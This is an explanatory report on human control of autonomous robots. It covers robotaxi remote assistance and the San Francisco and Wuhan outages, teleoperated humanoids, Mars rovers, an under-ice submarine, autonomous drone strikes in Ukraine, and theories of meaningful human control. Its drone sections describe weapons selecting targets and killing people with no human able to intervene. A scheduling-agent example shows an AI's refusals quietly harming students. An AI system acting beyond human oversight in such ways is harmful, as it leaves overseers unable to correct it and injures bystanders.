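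The ratio is less lopsided if only moving cars are counted. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, or 17 for each agent. Seventy people still couldn't steer 1,200 cars, so the figures support Waymo's statement that its agents don't drive.

The figures also give an upper limit on the attention an average ride can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, the average ride would get less than two minutes of their time.

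The ratio doesn't measure how often a car needs help. Waymo told Markey that an exchange with an agent typically lasts only seconds. If each one took ten seconds, the same staff could be answering about ten requests per ride, or roughly one per mile. They could also be spending most of the shift waiting for requests, and the ratio would be the same. It excludes mechanics and cleaners but includes agents who deal with the police and arrange towing after a collision.

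An auditor would need the intervention rate to tell a car that needs help every mile from one that hardly ever needs it. Markey asked for the rate, and his office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose it. In its letter, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging how its system performs. May Mobility pointed out that companies have no standard way of counting, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

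May Mobility has a point, because one company might count every request that a car sends while another counts only those that a person answers. A company could deal with this by publishing its definition next to its number.

Motional, which develops robotaxis, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that only about 6% did by 2026. This suggests that the software got better at going around such obstacles. But Motional didn't report how often remote interactions happened, so we can't tell whether the cars needed less help overall.

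Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, disclosed that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if they can't keep up. Even if each car can stop safely by itself, the size of the service still depends on how many remote staff are working.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. It was an unplanned test of robotaxis, because it raised the demand for human help across a whole fleet on the same day.

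In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and that they worked during smaller outages.

That Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They sent requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Police officers were already directing traffic, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

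*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, describes images of Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking other Waymo cars. Smith offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrived. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, but it does not show whether the company had too few people or used them badly. Smith also notes that staff who help one car at a time may not clear a jam in which cars are blocking one another.

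The figure of 7,000 crossings is impressive, but Waymo did not publish how many requests its cars sent or how many cars got stuck. Even a 1% failure rate would have meant 70 blockages in a city where traffic was already gridlocked.

An average intervention rate is useful when cars run into trouble at different times, because a small staff can then serve a large fleet. But a rate from an ordinary week would not have predicted what happened in the blackout, when all the cars met the same problem at once. An auditor should therefore ask for the rate in the worst hour on record as well as the average.

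Smith thinks the stalled cars also raise doubts about how companies classify their vehicles. On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 car can reach a safe state within its operating limits without a person, while a level 3 car may depend on someone to take over. Earlier in 2025, he had argued that a car counts as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better description for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

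He adds that police and fire crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Its count of 70 agents excludes them, although some do part of the recovery work.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan, including elevated expressways. The police started receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other vehicles ran into some of them, but the police recorded no injuries.

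In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger named Lu Guanggu says his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message that cited a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing fast and close. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

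Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One got through in about 15 seconds, then got out and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another was cut off each time they pressed it and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Passing traffic police rescued a third, but Apollo Go still charged that passenger the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

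#### What caused it

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which doesn't identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers more than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message in Lu's car and what customer service told the passenger who walked away both fit this explanation.

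By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. The Wuhan transport bureau had said on 2 April that it was looking for the root cause and would publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure. A lost connection followed by a programmed stop is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is not an official finding, and why the connection failed is still unclear.

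Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) treats Wuhan and San Francisco as the same kind of failure and attributes both to dependence on central cloud systems. That explanation fits Wuhan better than San Francisco, where, by Waymo's account, requests reached the staff but they couldn't keep up. In Wuhan, the cars seem to have lost contact with the staff and the central computers at the same time, so we can't tell from the event which of the two they needed. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could evidently still drive. It had probably stopped because of a rule that somebody wrote without considering what would happen if it applied to a hundred cars at once on an expressway.

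#### What the regulators did

Apollo Go suspended all commercial rides in Wuhan on 1 April. By the end of the month, Chinese authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences nationwide, barred companies from adding vehicles to their fleets and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). They also told the industry to inspect itself and correct its faults.

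Meanwhile, officials were finishing a national safety standard for automated driving. The 16 June draft, described in 王 (2026), *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, allows remote assistance for level 4 vehicles but does not let them rely on it to perform the driving task. If the connection becomes unstable or the remote help fails, the car has to respond using its own equipment, for example by making a safe stop. That would make part of the audit's last step a condition of approval. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as a safe stop, since the Wuhan cars also stopped without help.

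The freeze eased in July. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that the company Momenta had obtained a licence to test them in Shenzhen. On 4 August the industry ministry announced the finished standard, China's first mandatory one for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026) gives its starting date as 1 July, evidently in 2027. Manufacturers will have to run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before they deploy a system.

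Service in Wuhan itself has recovered more slowly. In early August, passengers could book Apollo Go cars again in three outlying districts, though some who tried in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reported that local officials said the cars were on road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. That seems inconsistent with the August bookings, and the restart may have been more tentative than it looked to the people who got a ride.

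### Whether a request for advice shows incapacity

The companies say that a car may ask for help even when it could manage without it. Waymo told Markey that its cars contact an agent in ambiguous situations where more context may help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". It called this a safety redundancy and said that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Motional said that its remote staff support the software rather than replace it.

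There is a good argument for this objection. A company could halve its request rate overnight by making its software less cautious, which might make its cars more dangerous, and a regulator who ranked companies by that rate alone would reward it for doing so. Waymo's response to the blackout also supports the objection to some extent. The company announced an update that would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the update works, at least some of the requests came from a cautious policy that Waymo could change.

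But outsiders can't check how far the objection holds, because the companies don't publish the relevant numbers, though they probably have them. When Motional's cars request help, they send the agent a proposed plan, and the agent approves it or suggests another. From a log of these sessions, the companies could count how often people approved the car's plan unchanged, how often they replaced it, and how often the car had no workable plan. Frequent approvals would support the companies, while frequent replacements would suggest that the cars need the help.

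May Mobility's sessions would need a separate count, because its agents approve manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The vehicle may be able to carry out such a manoeuvre, but the company has decided that a person should permit it first. A better driving system would therefore not necessarily remove the need for an agent.

Markey's office and the companies also disagree about what it means when a car pulls over after losing contact. The companies say this proves the car is safe without people. Markey's office says a car designed to stop working until the connection returns is relying on people. Both can be right, because a car may need no one to avoid a crash and still need someone to get its passenger home. The companies advertise getting people home, but their letters are mostly about safety.

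The San Francisco cars that waited in traffic lanes were a problem for both accounts, because they were neither finishing their trips nor safely out of the way. Advice can also be harmful. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an agent.

### Humanoid robots and hidden operators

An audit is even more useful for humanoid robots, because people watching one usually can't tell whether someone is controlling it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests, with remote staff controlling much of what they did and said. In one guest's video, a voice from the robot admitted that a human was assisting it. A year later, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a household humanoid from the company 1X, and reported that a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset had controlled it during every chore she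 saw. 1X planned to let owners book remote operators for chores that Neo could not yet do alone.

During such a session, the operator perceives the surroundings, decides what to do and directs most of the movement, while the robot's software keeps it upright. If the operator stopped for a minute, the robot would not move the dishes, whereas a Waymo car with no human input for a minute would drive on for several streets.

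These two cases are more than a year old, and neither shows what share of a humanoid's working time needs an operator. That share may fall quickly, because companies use recordings of teleoperated work to train the software meant to replace teleoperation. A buyer would want to know how many minutes of teleoperation each task needs per hour of useful work, measured in homes the manufacturer did not choose, and when the company took the measurements.

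An easier check is to turn off the network and see whether the robot keeps folding laundry. If it does, nobody is steering it remotely. If it stops, the buyer still has to find out whether it lost its connection to a human operator or only to a remote computer.

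## Robots that keep acting when no one can reach them

Some robots have to work without live human contact because signals reach them too late to be useful or not at all. They include rovers on Mars, submersibles under ice shelves and, more recently, armed drones without antennas. These robots are the hardest test of the claim that people must take part while a robot runs, but a weaker test of the claims that people must set its goals, start it and maintain it. Their behavior can't settle whether people ought to stay in charge of them.

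### The delay between Earth and Mars

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres a second. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* puts Mars between 55.7 million and 401.3 million kilometres from Earth. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the delay in one direction:

- At the nearest: 55,700,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 186 seconds, or 3.1 minutes.
- At the farthest: 401,300,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 1,339 seconds, or 22.3 minutes.

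NASA elsewhere gives the delays as about four and 24 minutes, slightly more than its own distances imply.

An operator on Earth who wanted to steer a Mars rover around a rock would have to wait between 6 and 45 minutes for the rover's picture to reach Earth and the order to travel back. NASA's Perseverance rover averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, so when Mars is farthest from Earth, it would travel about 69 metres before the order arrived. When Mars is nearest, it would travel less than 10 metres, and a patient operator could almost steer it remotely.

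*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team normally sends commands once per Martian day, in the morning, when Earth is in the sky above the rover. The rover therefore often waits most of a day for an order, much longer than the few minutes the signal takes to arrive.

### What Perseverance decides during a drive

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Perseverance and runs it for NASA, use the pictures the rover took after its last drive to pick rocks to measure, decide where it should go next and mark areas it must keep out of. Then they send the whole day's work as one plan. The rover measures the chosen rocks before it moves, because the pictures can't be used for aiming once it has left the spot. It then drives, photographs its new surroundings and sends the pictures to Earth for the next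 plan.

The Perseverance rover drives on its own. Its navigation software checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). The software compares possible routes by checking each wheel separately against the shape of the ground, then steers the rover along the best route that respects the marked areas. On 19 June 2025 the rover drove 411.7 metres, a record for one day on Mars, navigating around hazards on its own for 403 of them. In 2023, NASA reported that the rover had driven a 699.9-metre stretch without human review.

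JPL says that Perseverance has relied on autonomous driving for more than 90% of its journey. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the 42.3 kilometres driven up to 11 December 2025, but its breakdown by driving mode does not obviously add up to it. The rover avoided obstacles by itself for 75% of the distance, followed a path that people had sent from Earth for 23%, and for less than 1% checked the ground but would have stopped at an obstacle instead of going around it. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but the larger one may include stretches where the rover analysed the terrain while following a path sent from Earth. Three-quarters is the safer figure for the share of the distance in which the rover chose its own route.

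People also set the limits on what the rover can choose. At first the software ruled out any slope steeper than 16 degrees, a cautious limit based on driving a test rover in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, the ground was so steep or so rocky that Perseverance couldn't use its self-driving mode. Engineers ran simulations, relaxed some of the limits and rewrote parts of the software. In August 2025 the rover started using the new version, which let it drive itself in steeper places.

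When something goes wrong, people step in only after the drive has ended. The rover measures its progress by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. In late 2024 it reached ground with few features to track, and two drives stopped early. For the third attempt, planners switched off the usual safeguard and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover can still free itself after spinning its wheels in place for that distance.

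Perseverance can therefore easily pass the audit's test of losing human help for an hour. Losing help for a day is harder, because a fault can end the drive and leave the rover waiting for a new plan.

### Rocks that the rover picks for itself

After a drive, hours of daylight may pass before the science team sees the rover's new location. The rover has a laser that turns specks of rock into plasma so that an instrument can identify what they are made of, but nobody on Earth can aim it at rocks they haven't seen. During these hours, software called AEGIS chooses the targets. It takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks, and discards those that are too small, too far away or unsafe to aim at. It ranks the rest and points the instrument at the best one or two. It also checks that the laser will not hit the rover.

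According to JPL, the AEGIS software had chosen 293 targets on Perseverance and 596 on the older rover Curiosity by 11 May 2026. These totals don't show what share of targets the software chooses. Francis and colleagues report that it chose 56 of the 112 targets the laser measured over a stretch of 83 Martian days in 2024, and people chose the rest. Half is probably higher than its usual share, because the rover was covering a lot of ground at the time and people had fewer chances to pick rocks before each drive.

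Scientists decide how the rover ranks rocks, and they can adjust the ranking with every plan. The standard setting on Perseverance favours pale bedrock. The rover then uses the scientists' criteria to pick a rock that no person has seen. In its first year on Curiosity, AEGIS hit the preferred kind of target more than 93% of the time, against about 24% for aiming blind. The hit rate measures how well the rover does what the scientists would have done.

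AEGIS can also fail to pick anything. One drive ended on a slope with the camera tilted towards the sun, and AEGIS rejected every rock because it could not estimate the distances well enough. The team pointed the camera in another direction on the following days.

The team has also handed AI some of the planning done on Earth. The rover's first AI-planned drives, in December 2025, covered 210 and 246 metres, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Engineers still checked the commands before sending them.

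### Two weeks without orders

Every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. NASA then stops sending commands, because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt the radio signals and a corrupted command might do more harm than no command. The pause in November 2023 was to last two weeks, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*. The latest pause lasted about three weeks and was over by 20 January 2026, according to Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026).

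The rovers stay parked during these pauses but keep taking measurements. They pass the audit's one-week test, though people make it easier by planning ahead and giving them nothing risky to do. Perseverance's team had less warning of the wildfires near Los Angeles in January 2025. JPL closed, and the team suspended operations for 12 days. Perseverance then returned to normal work while some of its engineers were still displaced from their homes.

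Perseverance is a clear counterexample to the participation claim, because for hours at a time nobody can take part. It doesn't refute the goal claim, because people decide where the rover should go and what it should look for. It doesn't refute the starting claim either, because each day's drive begins with a plan from Earth, although the rover starts the individual steps itself.

### A submarine under the ice

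Seawater blocks most radio signals within a short distance. A submersible in open water can surface to use a satellite link, but one under an ice shelf can't. Anna Wåhlin and colleagues used Ran, an uncrewed research submarine that belonged to the University of Gothenburg, to map the underside of the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica (*Swirls and scoops*, 2024). In a series of dives over 27 days in 2022, Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the ice and got as far as 17 kilometres in.

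Ran had much less to decide than Perseverance. Its team programmed a route before each dive, and the software mostly had to follow that route and keep a safe distance from the ice and the seabed. Ran still refutes the participation claim, because a robot that acts while out of human contact is a counterexample even if its task is simple.

The evidence for the upkeep claim is much stronger. Between dives, people on the ship had to get Ran out of the water and recharge it. In January 2024 it went back under the same ice shelf and didn't return. It was working on its own, out of contact, so no one could help it. The team never recovered it and doesn't know what happened.

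### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times later reported that this drone was an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. According to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper based its account on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage.

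They believe the flight had two stages. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it stayed on course using terrain images in its memory. Near the station, it looked for a type of target its developers had trained it to recognise, which The Insider reports was propane tanks. It never reached them because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

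The Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking that nobody was steering:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- It contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition.
- Nobody had encrypted the computer, so the experts could look at the terrain images and at code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

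The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone by radio. Some drones in this war are steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead, but investigators would presumably have noticed the spool. The missing antenna is weaker evidence that the drone chose a target, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is the most important evidence of whether the drone chose its target, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it.

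Outsiders have confirmed some other parts of the Ukrainian account. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs. But the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The Ukrainian account is probably right because it is detailed and consistent with the hardware, but it comes from one side in a war.

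Before this, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator had already picked. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said more narrowly that this was the first documented case of civilians dying in an attack by a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

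According to the Ukrainian account, the drone selected propane tanks as its target, missed them and hit a building, killing these three people. Its developers built it to choose targets, but it would be misleading to say that it decided to kill these people, because they died when it missed the target it had chosen. Nobody could have called it back in those last seconds, even if they had seen people standing there.

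If the account is right, the strike refutes the participation claim in a case where human participation would have mattered a great deal. It also shows that the goal claim can be true but mean little. People gave the drone its goal by selecting the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, but they did so before the flight, without knowing who would be there when it arrived.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

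Ukraine had reportedly run a less restricted test two years earlier. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), New Scientist disclosed the test on 10 June 2026, and its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company.

Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. Kokhanovskyy, whose company ran the test, called the setting "Terminator mode". He said the company had not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

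Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones had no video feed or other connection. This made them fully autonomous, but it also means that nobody watched them select or attack anything. The evidence for the two deaths must have come from something other than the drones' transmissions. Even if the deaths are certain, it is hard to know whether a drone recognised a soldier or attacked a vehicle or shelter that happened to have a soldier next to it.

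The witness, Kokhanovskyy, also has an interest in the story because he makes drones. He told it at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). In August, Small Wars Journal still qualified the account with "if confirmed". It is also uncertain whether this was the first such case. In 2021, United Nations experts described drones in Libya that could attack without a connection to their operators, though they did not establish that any had killed someone that way.

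In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In the summer of 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody had reported deaths from attacks by these systems. Fedorov's remarks describe what Ukraine is developing but don't set out a policy on when its forces may use it.

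The goal in the Chasiv Yar test was less specific than the one in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone had to find a petrol station and attack a type of object. In Chasiv Yar, by Kokhanovskyy's account, people chose an area and treated everything in it as a target. People still set that goal and launched the drones, so the goal and starting claims are both true of this test, but that would not have protected a medic or a farmer who walked into the area.

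### Energy, repair and robots that build themselves

A robot can depend on people for upkeep even when nobody can stop it. A small quadcopter, for example, flies for well under an hour on one battery and depends on people for its energy. This dependence is almost useless as a safeguard, because an armed drone can do everything it was built to do before the battery runs out.

The Perseverance rover is at the other extreme. Its electricity comes from the heat of decaying plutonium, which people loaded before its 2020 launch, and nobody has touched the rover since. JPL has tested nearly all of the rover's subsystems and concluded that they can work until at least 2031.

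This doesn't mean that the rover looks after itself. Engineers can't replace a part, but they keep changing how the rover uses the parts it has:

- The wheel brakes were wearing more than expected, so engineers wrote a new sequence of commands that holds the motors still while the brakes release.
- One instrument lost the ability to focus in January 2024. The team now focuses it by moving the whole robot arm closer to the rock or further away.
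- A fast auxiliary computer has at least 46 memory cells that can't reliably hold their contents. Engineers wrote software that avoids them, and the rover repeats important calculations until two answers agree.

Maimone and colleagues describe a robotics team of up to 60 engineers behind this work. Over the period they cover, 25 members left because of layoffs, budget cuts, new jobs and other reasons, and budget cuts allowed the project to replace only 40% of them. They still call the period very productive, but the staff shortage delayed testing of new driving features. With no team at all, the rover would probably survive for a good while, but it would have only its existing software to handle each new fault.

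Robots on Earth can take over more of their own upkeep. Proteus, the warehouse robot, drives itself to a charger. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its humanoid Walker S2 swapping its own spent battery for a fresh one at a station, so it doesn't have to stand idle while a battery charges. Neither robot needs a person to plug it in, but both still depend on stations that people have to build, power and repair.

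Researchers at Columbia University have built robots that can add to their own bodies. *Robot Metabolism*, by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues (2025), describes a module called a Truss Link, a bar that can lengthen and shorten and has a magnetic connector at each end. A single link can crawl. When links meet, they can join into flat shapes such as a triangle, and flat shapes can fold themselves into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. In one experiment, a tetrahedron picked up an extra link and used it like a walking stick, which made it more than 66.5% faster downhill.

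The researchers required a robot to grow without physical help from anything except other robots made of the same parts. People could supply only energy and material, and the material had to be robots or robot parts. The experiment succeeded under these rules, showing that a robot can improve its body after people have finished building it. The researchers argue that the same design would also let a robot replace a broken part with a working one from another machine.

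The second rule also describes most of what people still have to provide. People made every link, with its motors, battery, electronics and magnets, charged it and put it within reach of the others. They also worked out the sequences of movements by which the links joined up. A Truss Link robot that found no more links could not grow further, because links cannot make more links.

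## What makes human control of a robot meaningful

The fact that some robots work out of contact with people does not settle the authority claim, that people ought to stay in charge. Most researchers who study control think that having someone approve what a robot does is too weak a way to keep people in charge. They have tried to define a stronger standard, meaningful human control, which requires that the robot's conduct responds to human reasons and that others can fairly hold a person responsible for it.

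### Why pressing a button is not enough

Suppose an armed robot outlines a figure in red on its operator's screen and waits for approval to fire. The operator has five seconds, can't see what is behind the figure, and has approved the last 200 outlines without noticing a mistake. The operator is strictly in the loop, because the robot won't fire without approval, but has little real control over the decision.

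*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains what such a person may lack. An operator may influence one part of a process while something else determines a more important part. In the example, somebody else decided which figures the software would outline. The operator may also have too little information or too few options. Even an operator who contributes a great deal may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Blaming that person would be unfair, and it might fail in court because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

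Militaries have commonly responded to the demand for control by keeping an operator "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls this requirement too loose, because operators have little time and incomplete information, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. More time would help, but armies use these machines largely to save time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about people who supervise systems that work much faster and on a much larger scale than humans can.

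### From weapons to robots in general

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. In 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed making that ban part of a broader duty under international law to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks.

The paper was not entirely consistent, as Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). It first asked the British government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and explain what that meant, then used the same phrase to define which weapons Britain should not develop. The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control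 might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people then read it as control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

The British government said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 (2015) replied in a briefing that human control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

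A year later, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that "meaningful" mainly signalled that governments still had to define the idea together. They offered four elements as a start:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
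- A person acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

They allowed the intervention to come from another system or process instead of a person, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days.

None of these elements is specific to weapons. Researchers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars, lorry convoys, surgical robots and smart homes, among other things.

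### The root of the idea in moral responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their account of control from the debate about free will. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible only if they have a special power to act free of ordinary causes. Machines have no such power, so on this view letting a machine make a decision might leave no one responsible for it. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if ordinary causes fully explain what they do.

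The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises it as requiring that a person act through a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, especially strong ones, and that the mechanism be the person's own. A sleepwalker who walks past a burning curtain moves under their own power but does not respond to the fire. Someone acting on a plan that a hypnotist implanted may respond well to reasons, but through a mechanism that belongs, in a sense, to the hypnotist.

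When people act through a robot, part of the mechanism that produces the action is inside the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two conditions for the whole arrangement of people and machine. They adapt the first, tracking, from the requirement to respond to reasons, and the second, tracing, from the requirement of ownership. Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but together they may not be sufficient.

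*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that engineers usually look at the causal link between a controller and a machine. Under this theory, control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. A rover might therefore count as under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it, while a robot steered by joystick might not.

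### A test for tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury level changes with the temperature but not with the humidity. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior.

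A reviewer can test whether a robot responds to the relevant reasons by changing one reason, keeping everything else the same, and watching what the robot does. For example, a hospital robot carrying linen could be sent down an empty corridor, then down the same corridor with a patient on crutches in it. The robot should slow down or give way to the patient. The reviewer can also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the patient's gown, which should make no difference. The test doesn't require reading the software, but it covers only the reasons the reviewer thinks of trying.

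A robot can pass the tracing test but fail the tracking test. Suppose a groundskeeper runs a robot mower at night. The tracing test is met because she knows that the mower can't detect hedgehogs, knows what its blade would do to one, and accepts that she would have to answer for it. But the tracking test is not, because a hedgehog on the lawn is a reason to stop, and the mower takes the same path whether or not one is there. If she ran it at noon instead, when hedgehogs are asleep elsewhere, she and the mower together would track that reason, even though the mower itself hadn't changed.

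### A test for tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it properly understands what it can do, what effects it may have and what is morally at stake. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) adds that this person must be able to act and must know that others may hold them responsible.

To test whether someone has meaningful control of a robot, a reviewer can ask the organisation to name that person and then interview them. The reviewer asks what the robot cannot perceive, whom it could hurt, how the person would stop it, and what they would be accountable for if they didn't. The reviewer then compares the answers with the test records and the person's contract. A signature on a form is weak evidence, because people sign forms about machines they don't understand.

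Suppose the hospital's linen robots pass every corridor test, but the company that built them has closed and the engineer who installed them has retired. The nurse listed as their supervisor has had no training and doesn't know she is listed. The robots track the relevant reasons, at least on the wards where somebody set them up properly, but their behaviour can't be traced back to anyone who understands it.

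Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a person who supervises an automated car without understanding traffic rules. This supervisor can't satisfy the tracing condition, but someone else might, because it requires only one suitable person. A company could exploit this by naming a competent engineer who is far from the street and has no influence over what happens there.

### Immediate wishes and wider reasons

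A robot can respond to the person at the controls but not to anyone else. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore distinguished between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from it. A driver's intention to brake now is proximal, the plan to get home safely is more distal, and society's norms about how to treat other road users are more distal still. Baum and colleagues use their example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly but still fails to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

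Baum and colleagues give the example of a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to this pattern but could not see it from any single refusal. Similarly, delivery robots in a fleet could each choose the quietest street and together fill it, and a reviewer who tested one robot at a time would find nothing wrong.

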